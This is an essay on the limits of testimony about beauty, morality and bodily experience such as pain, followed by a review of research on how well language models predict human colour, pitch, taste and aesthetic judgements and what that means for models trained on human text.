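A cyclist who cannot teach a beginner to balance by talking may also struggle to tell him how balancing feels. The same goes for pain, effort and hunger, which people know by feeling them in their own bodies. If testimony about beauty and morality is defective, testimony about these embodied experiences might be defective for the same reason. The argument by analogy runs as follows:

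1. Aesthetic and moral knowledge resist testimony because they have some feature, G.
2. Knowledge of embodied experience also has G.
3. So knowledge of embodied experience resists testimony too.

Optimists about testimony reject the first premise. Pessimists who accept it still have to find a single feature G that explains why testimony is limited for both beauty and morality, and then show that pain has G too.

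The argument by analogy is plausible only for knowledge of what toothache is like. When a woman tells her brother that she has toothache, he can learn that her tooth hurts even if he has never had toothache himself. Faulkner (2021), in *Communicating your point of view*, makes a similar point with an example from Tyler Burge. A man believes that he has arthritis in his thigh, which is impossible because arthritis affects only joints. He does not fully understand what arthritis is, but he still learns that he has it in his ankle when his doctor tells him.

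### Descriptions, experts and understanding

One candidate for G is that nobody can derive the verdict from a description. Sibley thought this was true of the delicacy of a vase, and it seems true of pain. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) states that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone. Nor can anyone work out exactly how hungry a man feels from the time of his last meal, or how hard a climb felt from his pulse. He may feel the room spin while an observer sees him standing perfectly still. But this candidate works no better for pain than it did for beauty, because the woman can simply tell her brother about her toothache, and he doesn't have to deduce it from an X-ray.

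Some doctors nevertheless act as if they must make the deduction themselves. *The downgrading of pain sufferers' credibility* (Rosàs Tosas, 2021) reviews research on why people with chronic pain are so often disbelieved. One reason is that doctors look for damaged tissue, although in most cases of chronic pain any original injury has healed. Rosàs Tosas argues that IASP's earlier definition, which linked pain to "actual or potential tissue damage", left such patients unable to claim legitimately that they were in pain. This criticism seems unfair, because the definition also covered experiences that people describe in terms of such damage. IASP has since replaced that clause, and the definition now covers experiences that resemble those associated with damage, whether or not anyone describes them.

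Another possible explanation for the limit is that experts are hard to identify. This is much less of a problem for pain, because people are usually well placed to report their own. A woman needs no training or track record to know that her tooth hurts. If fifty people find a film dull, someone who admired it has a reason to watch it again, but the woman has no reason to doubt her toothache because fifty other people have healthy teeth. Unlike Kant's judge of beauty, she does not claim that everyone should agree with her.

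Listeners can doubt whether someone who reports being in pain is honest. Rosàs Tosas quotes Elaine Scarry, who wrote in *The Body in Pain* that having pain may be the clearest example of certainty, and hearing about another person's pain the clearest example of doubt. Prejudice often determines whom listeners believe. Doctors have tended to be more likely to undertreat pain in young, female, poor and minority patients.

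It is harder to report how much something hurts. Doctors often ask patients to rate a pain from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst pain they can imagine. Suppose two patients have equally strong pains, but one can imagine a pain only slightly worse and the other can imagine one twice as bad. If each rates the pain in proportion to that maximum, the first might say 9 and the second 5. A listener who compares their numbers will be misled, even though neither patient is mistaken about how they feel. Ratings of effort and hunger that refer to an imagined maximum have the same problem.

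People have special authority about how they feel, but they are less reliable about the bodily condition that causes the feeling. Someone with toothache may point to the wrong tooth, and someone who has been drinking may feel steady while she sways.

This also counts against the suggestion that the hearer lacks what Eleanor lacked, a grasp of why something is so. The woman need not know why her tooth hurts, and her dentist may understand the cause far better. A physiologist may understand better than a runner why the last mile felt so hard. If the runner knows something the physiologist doesn't, it is how the last mile felt.

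### Lacking an ability or a feeling

The analogy works best if G is the lack of an ability or feeling. A man who has never had a toothache cannot remember one and may imagine it badly. Similarly, someone who has only heard a film praised cannot yet enjoy it, and Eleanor may believe that eating meat is wrong without feeling anything about it.

Faulkner argues that pessimism about all three kinds of testimony has the same explanation: in each case, knowledge rests on facts that are visible only from a subjective point of view. He thinks a hearer can come to know something by trusting a speaker only if she could state grounds, or direct him to grounds, that would in principle let him know it for himself. A physicist who tells a lay person that E = mc² can do this. A person describing an experience cannot, because her grounds include what the experience was like for her, and a description that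 is open to anyone leaves out her point of view.

Faulkner extends the argument to morality with Hills's example of Ron, an extremist who would like to kill someone but refrains because his rabbi says it would be wrong. Even if Ron learned to reason correctly about killing, his only motive might still be to do what the rabbi says. Faulkner concludes that moral knowledge requires the outlook of a virtuous person, which includes being moved by the right reasons. He thinks aesthetic knowledge also depends on a point of view, provided nobody can grasp what makes a painting beautiful without experiencing it.

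The condition on transmission seems too strict. The woman with toothache cannot give her brother grounds for knowing at first hand that her tooth hurts, since only she can feel it. Yet if he trusts her, he surely knows that it does. Faulkner might reply that her brother can know this only by treating her words as evidence, as a doctor treats a rash as evidence of measles. But Faulkner himself points out that speakers normally want people to believe them, not to treat their words as evidence in this way. The extension to morality is also doubtful, because Ron's bad motives may be a fault in his character rather than a gap in his knowledge.

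Faulkner accepts that the three domains differ in what it takes to acquire the right point of view. Mary only has to leave her room and look at a tomato, whereas a moral outlook takes years of upbringing. He cites Richard Moran's observation that readers of *Macbeth* can easily imagine that Macbeth never murdered Duncan, but resist imagining that the murder was unfortunate only because it cost Macbeth a night's sleep. Faulkner places beauty in between, since people must see a painting and may also need some education in taste. Pain and hunger belong with Mary's case. Nobody has to be brought up to feel hungry, and someone who can't imagine an unfamiliar pain isn't refusing to adopt an outlook that repels him.

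Faulkner allows that a listener can gain the speaker's knowledge by imagining her point of view well enough. He holds knowledge based on such imagining to the same standard as knowledge based on experience, and he does not count a mere description as experiential knowledge. Cath's account fits pain better because it treats such knowledge as a matter of degree. Cath asks readers to suppose they could imagine sitting in a favourite park so perfectly that it felt just like being there. They could then make the imagining gradually worse by turning the grass a lurid green or taking away the warmth of the sun. Most people's attempts to imagine someone else's pain probably fall somewhere along such a scale.

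The same limit applies to people's memories of their own pain. Cath suggests that someone may know best what an experience is like while she is having it, and calls this "platinum" knowledge. A woman remembering a labour from ten years ago has lost some of that knowledge, so she too may have to rely partly on what she wrote or said at the time.

Severe pain can also leave people unable to describe it. Scarry argued that such pain destroys language and reduces people to cries. According to Rosàs Tosas, many later writers accept this but think that people in pain can still use metaphors, as when a patient says that an elephant is sitting on her chest. The metaphor helps because her listener has felt something heavy press on him.

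### No duty to make up one's own mind

No norm requires people to make up their own minds about another person's pain, so the last candidate, suggested by the unusability view, does not apply here. It would be absurd for the brother to say that his sister may well be right about her toothache but that he ought to reach his own view. IASP states the opposite norm, that others should respect a person's report that an experience is painful.

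Refusing to believe such a report can also wrong the person who makes it. In *Inaudible and invisible*, Bornemann-Cimenti (2026) argues that by disbelieving a patient in pain, a doctor both denies her credibility and refuses to acknowledge her as someone who is suffering. She may go without treatment or sick leave as a result. Someone who insists on seeing a film before agreeing that it is beautiful does no comparable wrong to the friend who praised it.

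Believing a patient is not always enough. Bornemann-Cimenti discusses critics who point out that doctors may still fail patients by not asking further questions or not being moved to help. Other critics doubt that research on this kind of injustice in medicine is coherent or well supported. But the difference between pain and films does not depend on that research, since ordinary people already expect their friends to believe them when they say something hurts.

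A different norm applies to people who claim to know what someone else's life is like. In 2017 an Australian charity held a fundraising event at which chief executives slept outside for a night, and some wore virtual reality headsets that simulated homelessness. People who saw the pictures called the event "tone deaf". As Cath explains, critics pointed out that the executives knew the experience was not real and that they could stop whenever they liked. Someone who claims to know what homelessness is like also implies that they have lived through it, just as someone who says "The climb is exhausting" implies that they have done the climb. Outsiders may still believe what homeless people or climbers tell them, because such norms restrict only what outsiders may say about their own knowledge.

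### Deferring to people with lived experience

Some people go further and say that outsiders should defer to those with lived experience of a hardship. Jones's example of Peter, who ought to take the women's word about which men are sexist, supports a modest version of this demand. Stronger versions draw on standpoint epistemology, the view that what people know depends partly on their social position and that marginalised people are better placed to learn some things.

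Lidal Dror doubts that living under oppression gives people knowledge about it that others could not in principle acquire. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (Vanello, 2025) describes Dror's variation on the story of Mary. Jane is a white expert on the Black civil rights movement who knows every descriptive and normative fact about the oppression of Black people in the United States. Dror accepts that Jane does not know how it feels to be a Black woman facing racial discrimination. But she may understand how racism works as well as anyone, because what makes oppression wrong is largely how people are treated, for example unequally or with less freedom.

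Dror allows that oppressed people tend to know more in practice, because they have more relevant experiences and more reason to think about them. He also makes an exception for claims that depend on how people feel. The target of a remark is better placed to know whether it hurt. Authority about pain has the same limits, since the woman knows that her tooth hurts but may not know why. Dror also concludes that privileged people are often to blame for their ignorance of oppression, since they could have learned about it.

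Vanello replies that people who have been wronged can gain a kind of moral understanding that Jane lacks. In the 1970s Carmita Wood, an administrator at Cornell University, left her job after a scientist there repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, she could not bring herself to describe what had happened. She said her reasons were personal, and the office turned her down. The concept of sexual harassment did not yet exist. Women later developed such concepts by working out together what their experiences had in common. Vanello argues that Wood also had to rebuild her sense of who she was as someone to whom this had happened, that the pain of doing so was part of the wrong, and that only someone who has been through it can understand that part in the same way.

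Vanello does not claim that victims understand every aspect of a wrong better than other people. Historians can explain how European antisemitism led to the Holocaust, but their work cannot replace survivors' accounts of living with what happened to them. This seems right, though it is consistent with much of Dror's view. Jane can learn from Wood that harassment causes this pain and count it among the reasons harassment is wrong, but she cannot fully learn how the pain feels. In such cases moral understanding is hard to pass on because part of it is knowledge of an experience.

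Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, objects to deference on political grounds. A journalist named Helen offered to give him a story she had been planning, because she had no idea what it was like to be Black. Táíwò is Black, but he is a philosophy professor who, like Helen, had not grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. He argues that this problem is common, because members of a disadvantaged group who reach universities and newsrooms have usually had advantages that most of the group lack. Deferring to them can give more power to the group's elite while the people worst affected remain unheard.

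He thinks deference harms both sides. It gives those who defer an excuse to avoid responsibility, and it puts a burden that everyone should share on people who have been through trauma. He also doubts that suffering makes people wise, remarking that "oppression is not a prep school". Suffering can teach people something if they work on it together, but he thinks it more often does damage.

Táíwò's preferred model is the campaign over contaminated water in Flint, Michigan. In 2014 the city changed its water supply, and within a month residents reported that their tap water was discoloured and had an alarming smell. State officials insisted that it was safe and produced a report that left out two contaminated samples. Residents then worked with scientists, handed out testing kits and proved the officials wrong. Táíwò says that they needed people to take the lead out of their water, not to understand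 how it felt to be poisoned. Their reports of the water's colour and smell were ordinary factual testimony, which officials should have taken seriously from the start.

His argument gives no reason to doubt what people say about their own feelings. It counts against treating one person as an authority on a whole group, or on matters outside that person's experience. Cardiff University's *Zetetic standpoint epistemology* defends a moderate position, on which there are good reasons to seek evidence from oppressed people, though moral reasons might still justify something closer to full deference. It also notes that a person's social position can be a useful clue when nothing more is known about their experience. Helen, however, could have asked Táíwò about his. He eventually suggested that they write something together.

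### How much of the analogy survives

A narrower version of the original argument survives these objections:

1. To appreciate a film, feel the wrongness of an act or imagine a pain, a person needs a response of her own.
2. Someone else's words can prompt and guide that response, but they cannot supply it if she lacks the experience or imagination it requires.
3. So she can know that what she has been told is true and still lack something that the speaker has.

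This version gives her no reason to doubt what the speaker says. Pessimists think that someone who merely accepts a verdict about a film or a moral question has not judged it properly, but nobody thinks this about someone who accepts that another person is in pain.

Words can still convey something about how a bodily experience feels, since nearly every adult has been in pain, hungry, tired and dizzy and can build on that. The rare people who are born unable to feel pain are closer to Mary in her room. Such a person may never know what a burn feels like, but she can learn from others that burns hurt, and she can keep a child away from a hot stove.

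## How well language models predict human sensory and aesthetic judgements

A text-only language model has no senses at all, whereas someone born unable to feel pain can still see, hear and touch. The model learns by predicting the next word in written text, so whatever it can predict about how red compares with orange must come from what people have written. To find out how much a model can predict this way, researchers ask language models the questions psychologists ask people about colours, sounds, tastes and pictures, and compare the answers. Some also have a practical motive. Dickson, Maini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans* that collecting people's judgements is slow and expensive, and that models might be able to stand in for people.

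Many leading models now learn from images as well as text, and some also from sound. Their scores measure how well they predict human judgements, but not how much of that ability they could have learned from text alone.

### A comparison with three colours

In a typical experiment, a researcher describes two colours to a model in writing, often using the codes that specify colours on a computer screen. She asks how similar they are on a scale from 0 to 1, and repeats the question for every pair. She then calculates the correlation between the model's ratings and the average ratings of people who looked at the colours. Here are some invented ratings for red, violet and green:

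| Pair | People's average | Model | Someone who knows only wavelengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red and violet | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Green and violet | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Red and green | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each column has an average of 0.3. Subtracting this leaves 0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 for the people and 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for the model. Multiplying these numbers pair by pair and adding the results gives 0.10. The squares of the people's numbers add up to 0.14 and those of the model's to 0.08, so the correlation is

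r = 0.10 / √(0.14 × 0.08) ≈ 0.94.

The last column shows why colour is an interesting test. People find red and violet fairly similar, which is why colours form a wheel and not a line. But someone who knew only their wavelengths would rate them as the least similar pair, because they lie at opposite ends of the visible spectrum. The correlation between the last column and people's ratings is −0.93.

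Three pairs are far too few for a real test, but 14 colours give 91 pairs. The model's ratings can also differ from people's even when the correlation is high. If the model had rated every pair 0.2 higher, the correlation would still be 0.94.

People disagree, which limits how well anything can predict their ratings. Researchers often estimate this limit by splitting the raters into two groups and correlating the groups' averages. If the two groups barely agree, a model's low score may be due more to inconsistent ratings than to the model.

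### Six kinds of sensation

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, tested three OpenAI models, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, released between 2020 and 2023. For each pair, they showed the model three examples of real human ratings, always the same three, and then asked for its own. They averaged ten answers per pair. These are the correlations they highlight:

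| Sensation | What the model received | Correlation with people | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | Frequencies of 25 notes | 0.92 | GPT-4 |
| Loudness | Decibel levels of 8 tones | 0.89 | GPT-3.5 |
| Colour | Screen codes for 14 colours | 0.89 | GPT-4 |
| Consonants | Phonetic symbols for 16 recordings | 0.57 | GPT-4 |
| Taste | Names of 10 flavours | 0.54 | GPT-3.5 |
| Timbre | Names of 12 instruments | 0.42 | GPT-3.5 |

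Marjieh and colleagues turned GPT-4's colour ratings into a map, using the method that Shepard and Cooper had used with blind adults, and the colours formed the familiar wheel. Pitch ratings produced a spiral. People hear notes as less alike the further apart they are, except that notes an octave apart sound especially similar. The models' similarity ratings also jumped at exactly 12 semitones, so each turn of the spiral was one octave. The spiral in their paper came from GPT-3, which had learned only from text.

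"Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities" reports agreement among people only for pitch and consonants. The correlation between two groups of raters was 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. GPT-4's correlations with the average of all the raters were slightly higher, at 0.92 and 0.57, and the paper concludes that GPT-4 was on a par with people. This is too generous for consonants, because each group's average contains more chance variation than the average of all the raters. If 0.46 is the plain correlation between the two groups, the standard formula implies that a perfect predictor of the underlying average would score about 0.79, well above GPT-4's score. For pitch, the same calculation gives 0.97, so GPT-4 is close to the limit.

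GPT-4's additional training on images does not seem to explain its lead over GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone. It improved on their average by about 0.15 for colour, and by about as much for pitch, taste and consonants, where images should hardly help. Both older models scored above 0.6 on colour, pitch and loudness.

### Matching colours without labels

A model can make large mistakes and still reach a correlation of 0.8 with human judgements. It might rate reds as more similar to each other than to blues, yet confuse the individual reds. Kawakita and colleagues (2023), in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, therefore used a stricter test. They took similarity ratings of 93 colours from 426 people with normal colour vision and from GPT-4, and removed the labels from both sets. A computer then searched for the pairing of the two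 sets of colours that best aligned their patterns of similarity.

The invented ratings above show how this can work. In the people's column, one colour stands out because it is fairly close to a second colour (0.6) and slightly close to the third (0.2). One colour stands out in the same way in the model's column, with ratings of 0.5 and 0.3. Both are violet, and the computer could match them without knowing the name. Of the two remaining colours, the one closer to violet is red in both columns.

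With 93 colours, the computer matched 91.4 per cent of GPT-4's colours to the same colours in the human data. Random pairing would get about 1 per cent right. This partly answers the earlier worry that someone could know all the relations between colours and still attach the names to the wrong ones. Real colours are evidently spaced unevenly enough that their relations identify nearly all of them, at least for someone who already has another set of colours to match them with.

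The result is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from words, because GPT-3.5, the text-only model, matched only 11.8 per cent. Its ratings still correlated with people's at 0.62, compared with 0.77 for GPT-4. So GPT-3.5 had learned roughly where each colour belongs, but not precisely enough to tell it from its neighbours. GPT-4 may have done better because it was trained on images, or because it was larger and trained on more text. When Kawakita and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4 the colours themselves instead of their codes, it did slightly worse.

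They also collected ratings from 257 people with red–green colour blindness. The computer could match only 7.5 per cent of these people's colours with those of people with normal vision, so GPT-4 came much closer to normal colour vision than the colour-blind participants did. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because the participants rated colours as they saw them. Shepard and Cooper had found that colour-blind people produce the normal colour wheel when they judge colour names instead.

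### Memory, calculation or usage

A model might predict people's ratings because those ratings were in its training data. This is possible for four of the six data sets that Marjieh and colleagues used, which came from older publications. The researchers collected the other two, for pitch and consonants, too recently for the models to have been trained on them. GPT-4 predicted the pitch ratings as well as any of the others, so memorisation cannot be the main explanation for that result.

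A language model might also work out the answer from facts that people have written down. This would be easy for loudness, because the eight tones ranged from 71.1 to 74.6 decibels and subtracting one level from another shows which tones are closest. For pitch, a model could calculate how many semitones separate two frequencies and use the textbook fact that notes an octave apart sound alike. When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to explain its pitch ratings, its explanations included octaves and frequency ratios. Such explanations may not describe how a model reached its answer, but they show that it had the facts it needed.

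GPT-4 could also have calculated how similar colours are from their codes, which specify how much red, green and blue light a screen should emit. Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4 with two standard formulas for the distance between colours, known as RGB and LAB. The formulas' correlations with people's ratings were 0.60 and 0.71, not far below GPT-4's 0.77. In the matching test, however, the formulas got only 5.4 and 4.3 per cent of the colours right. GPT-4 was evidently not just applying one of these formulas, though another formula might have scored higher.

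The correlations for taste and timbre are lower, at 0.54 and 0.42, but they may be better evidence of what can be learned from language itself. Nobody can calculate from the names alone how similar quinine and salt taste, so a model has to rely on statements such as "quinine is bitter" or on differences in how people write about the two. The correlations suggest that these sources contain real but limited information. It is hard to tell how limited, because Marjieh and colleagues do not report how well people agreed with each other about taste and timbre.

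The best evidence that models learn from usage comes from a second experiment by the same researchers, in which people and models chose names for 330 colours. Russian has separate everyday words for darker and lighter blue, *siniy* and *goluboy*. When asked in Russian, GPT-4 divided the blues between these two words roughly as Russian speakers do, although the colour codes it was given were the same as in English. A formula for the distance between colours cannot explain this, because it gives the same result in every language. GPT-4 still made mistakes, such as calling 46 of the colours turquoise in English, when people chose that name for only 15.

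*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) examines how five small text-only models from 2023 and 2024, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, represent colours internally. The researchers gave the models colour descriptions written by people, such as "dark green" and "shark skin", and checked whether descriptions of similar colours produced similar internal states. On a scale where 1 would be a perfect match with the LAB formula, the match for comparable samples of these descriptions peaked at between 0.20 and 0.26, usually in the first few processing layers, and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last.

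The match was three to four times better for descriptions that contained a basic colour word such as "green", as one would expect if the models learn about colour from the words that appear with colour words, as in "sky blue" and "blood red". The overall match was poor, but LAB is an imperfect standard because it failed to match people's own judgements in detail, and the models had to interpret some very vague descriptions. Even so, a simple program could use one model's internal states to tell warm colours from cool ones 96.7 per cent of the time.

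### Smell, touch, movement and the inside of the body

Colours can be specified by codes and musical notes by frequencies, but the feeling of silk or a stomach ache has no code, so researchers often ask about words instead. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, used two large collections of human ratings covering about 4,442 words. People had rated "flower", for example, on how pleasant the idea is, how strongly they experience it through each of six senses, and how much they experience it through actions with each of five parts of the body. The sixth sense was interoception, or sensing the inside of one's own body, as in hunger or a racing heart.

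Xu and colleagues put the same questions to two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and to two also trained on images, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. They then checked whether each model's answers matched individual people's answers as well as those people's answers matched each other. They tested all four models on seven features that do not directly concern the senses or movement, such as pleasantness. In 16 of these 28 comparisons, the model did not do detectably worse than another person would have. The same was true in only 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for movement, and the model in all six was GPT-4.

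*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, found that GPT-4's ratings matched people's about as well as people's ratings matched each other's for touch, taste, sight and interoception, but not for smell or hearing. For actions with the feet and legs, GPT-4's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.58, and GPT-3.5's was 0.38. Both models' correlations were above 0.90 for pleasantness.

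Xu and colleagues suggest that movement is hardest for the models because people seldom describe it, or because knowledge of movement depends more on moving. The first suggestion fits the finding that blind people have trouble learning the typical colours of animals because others rarely mention them. Similarly, people seldom write that kicking involves the foot, because everyone already knows it.

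They also argue that learning from images helps, because GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features connected with sight. For how easy a word is to picture, the correlation rose from 0.26 to 0.91. But later results make this explanation doubtful. *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?* reports correlations above 0.82 on the same feature for all four models it tested, on words that English speakers learn early. One of them, Llama 3.1 405B, is a text-only model from 2024, so a model can do well on this feature without having seen any pictures.

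Learning from images doesn't guarantee accurate predictions either. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (2026), Wu, Conde and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024 that accepts images. When it rated how strongly people experience things by sight, its ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with human ratings. After Wu and colleagues trained it further on human ratings of other words, a measure of how well its overall pattern of ratings matched people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

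This means that low scores in the other results may partly reflect a model's failure to use the scale as people do. Training only on Dutch sensory ratings also improved the model's English ratings of movement, which suggests that it already had some relevant knowledge and learned how to apply it. If a few thousand ratings can raise scores for other words, then contamination, the leaking of test material into a model's training data, could inflate its score even on words whose ratings were not leaked. GPT-4o-mini's poor initial scores show that it, at least, had not memorised the ratings in a form it could use.

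Smell and taste improved least, with the correlation for taste rising only from 0.36 to 0.56. Wu and colleagues point out that people rate most words close to zero for both senses, which leaves little variation to learn from. Tests on smells themselves have had some success. *Odor Maps from the LLM-derived similarity scores* (2026) compared three generations of language models, from word-based systems of the 2010s to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and found that the newest kind could infer the words people use to describe odours. Predicting that people would call a chemical "fruity" is useful to a perfume maker, but it is a different ability from distinguishing that chemical from two other fruity smells.

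Pain has received less attention. The nearest evidence comes from ratings of interoception, which measure how strongly people feel something inside the body, not how it feels. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) compares four OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, on ratings of strength across the senses. The larger models came close to people overall, but all four differed from people more than people differed from each other.

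Newer models do not always match people's judgements more closely. GPT-4 came closer than GPT-4o in that comparison, although *Contextual assembly of lexical functions in large language models* found that more recent models generally gave more humanlike ratings. How researchers ask the question may matter more than the model's age. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) reports tests in which 21 leading and open models freely listed properties of abstract concepts, without a rating scale to prompt them. Their answers consistently differed from people's by a wide margin. A free list tests whether a model mentions smell unprompted, which a question about smell cannot do.

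### Predicting what people find beautiful

Tests on photographs use models that have learned from images, so these tests cannot show what a model can learn about beauty from words alone. In *Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, three of the leading models of June 2025, to rate 347 photographs that more than 500 people had already rated. The models' average ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's but were about 1.3 points higher on a scale from 1 to 9.

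The models' ratings also differed less from a typical person's than another person's ratings did. A rater can do this just by staying near the average, without sharing anyone's taste. Suppose three people rate a photograph 3, 5 and 7. Any two of them differ by about 2.7 points on average, but someone who always answers 5 differs from them by only about 1.3.

Abe and colleagues also asked what each photograph made the viewer feel, and where in the body. People who found a photograph beautiful tended to report sensations in the upper abdomen. The models mostly failed to predict this, and their answers linked beauty with less feeling in the hands and feet. Their answers also linked beauty with awe, but the human ratings did not. The models may have learned these associations from writing about beauty, which often mentions awe but seldom the stomach.

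In *Undertone*, Jadhav, Beriwala and Kim (2026) tested how well models predict people's average rating of a photograph and how well they predict one person's. They used 31,220 photographs, each rated by about 25 people, and combined the scores of six fairly small open models. None of the models had been trained on these ratings, but their combined score had a correlation of 0.835 with the average human rating. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5, from 2025, had scored 0.735 in an earlier test by other researchers on the same photographs. Models trained directly on these ratings reach 0.91 to 0.94.

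The photographs and their ratings were public, so the models might have memorised the ratings in training. To check, Jadhav and colleagues compared each model's scores on the photographs developers normally use for training with its scores on those normally kept for testing. One model did suspiciously better on the training photographs, but leaving it out raised the combined score slightly, to 0.845, so memorised ratings are unlikely to explain the result.

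The models' correlation with individual people's ratings was lower, at 0.60. Part of this drop is unavoidable, because a single person's ratings vary from day to day and averaging smooths out that variation. But part of it reflects real differences in taste, especially in art. For paintings and other artworks, the models' correlation with individuals was only 0.28. A system trained on other people's ratings of art to predict the average taste reached 0.42, and adding 100 of the person's own ratings raised this to 0.63. Those ratings would not have helped so much if the only problem were that people are inconsistent.

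This bears on any claim that a model has learned what is beautiful. The friend who recommended a film at the start of this report was useful because her listener knew her track record. A model that predicts the average viewer's judgement is more like a website that averages reviews. It can predict fairly well how people will respond to a photograph of a sunset, but it is a poor guide to whether a particular person will admire a particular painting.

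### Predicting a verdict and reaching one

Some results suggest that a model can predict a person's taste better than that person can. In *AI Outperforms Humans in Personalized Image Aesthetics Assessment* (2026), Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi asked 30 people in their twenties to each rate 300 photographs from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, interviewed them about what they liked. A system that combined the interviews, the features of the photographs and most of each person's ratings predicted the remaining ratings with an average error of about 0.55 points.

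Other participants who had seen the same ratings and interview notes predicted the ratings less accurately than the system, and their mistakes leaned towards their own tastes. When the people whose ratings the system had predicted rated the photographs again more than two weeks later, their new ratings differed from their old ones by more than the system's predictions did.

When people rated the photographs again, they were judging them afresh, whereas the system was predicting a rating. Someone who gives a picture 4 one week and 3 the next may have been in a different mood or noticed something new, so the difference isn't a prediction error. The interviews also contributed little. A conventional image-rating program trained on the same people's ratings had an average error of 0.56.

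In tests on music, a model can also predict ratings without judging what it hears. *What Do Audio-Language Judges of Generated Music Listen For?* (2026) examines models that accept sound and rate music made by other AI systems. Fourteen experts had rated 2,748 clips, each generated from a written request. Some requests tend to lead to better music than others, so a model could partly predict the experts' ratings from the request alone. The researchers therefore estimated how well anyone could predict the ratings without listening, and treated only a score above that level as evidence of listening. They also swapped the clips to see whether a model's rating depended on the music it received. Few tests on pictures or stories include a comparison of this kind.

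It is hard to decide whose verdict on writing a model should predict, because readers disagree. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compares 28 readers with graduate training in writing and 516 other college-educated readers. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), agreement about the quality of a passage was 0.41 among the trained readers and 0.08 among the others. When the AI systems worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred human writing and the others preferred the AI writing, so a model cannot agree with both groups. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) also finds distinct types of reader, including one made up mostly of lay readers who value rich vocabulary and easy reading. An average score for a story may therefore not match any reader's opinion.

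Models that rate writing also favour some texts that people do not. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated stories by humans and by language models about equally on most of 11 measures, while a model acting as judge clearly favoured the machine-written ones. The model was not told which were which, so it was apparently responding to something in the style. But some model ratings do help predict human preferences. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's originality scores for passages helped predict which ones experts preferred, though its scores for whether the wording made sense in context did not.

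A model may also recognise the text it is rating. *What is Good?* (2026) reports that DeepSeek R1, a model from 2025, gave higher scores to passages by famous authors than to imitations that researchers had written in the same styles. The researchers acknowledge that the famous passages may have been better, but the model's training data also included a great deal of praise for their authors. If that praise raised the scores, the model was relying on reputation, as Gorodeisky and Marcus's voter did when she put *Timbuktu* on her list because of its reviews.

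## What the limits imply for systems trained on human reports

Taking a critic's word requires believing the critic, and it isn't obvious that a language model in training believes anyone. Still, a model that rates a novel highly because critics have praised its author seems to be taking their word for it. If it is, every limit on testimony should apply to text-only models, since they learn almost everything from what people have written.

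### Testimony or evidence

In the first stage of training, a computer gives the model a passage without its next word. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the computer then adjusts the model so that the real one would have scored higher. Suppose that ten reviews of a film begin in the same way, and that seven go on to call it beautiful and three to call it dull. A reader who wants to know whether the film is beautiful has to decide whom to believe, but the model does not. If it gives "beautiful" a probability of q and "dull" the rest, its average penalty is

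−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The penalty is lowest, at about 0.61, when q is 0.7. Setting q at 0.99 to reflect the majority view would raise the penalty to about 1.39, even if the film is beautiful. At this stage, the model is like the statistician who used a friend's praise to predict prizes without trusting her about anything.

Such a model can still learn about more than words. In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) point out that models are too small to memorise all their training text. To predict it well they have to compress it, and the compressed form may capture some of the processes that produced the text, including the events people were writing about. They describe an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a small language model on lists of moves from random games of Othello. The lists did not describe the board, but the researchers could work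 out the position of every piece from the model's internal state. When they altered that state to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. The model cannot have learned about the board by taking anyone's word, because a move in Othello is not a claim. Kelli, the blind four-year-old, similarly learned something about seeing from the way people use the word "see".

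An Othello board has only 64 squares, and the model had more than a million training examples. Yildirim and Paul doubted that ordinary text covers the world so thoroughly. They expected language models to have mostly "instrumental knowledge", the ability to perform tasks, and only some "worldly knowledge", which draws on an internal model of how things work. GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, answered correctly in all ten trials that it is easier to balance a ball on a box than a box on a ball. When they replaced "ball" and "box" with "sphere" and "cube", it answered wrongly in eight trials out of ten. This suggests that it was relying partly on familiar phrases, though the result is weak evidence about what later models can do.

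One can also argue that the training text is testimony. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) identifies three things that mainstream theories expect of people who testify: they intend to testify, others can hold them responsible for what they say, and others can trust them. People who write textbooks and film reviews meet all three conditions. Their statements also count as testimony on Lackey's definition, whoever or whatever reads them. But a reader need not treat a text as testimony even if it is, and the first stage of training does not require the model to accept anything the text says.

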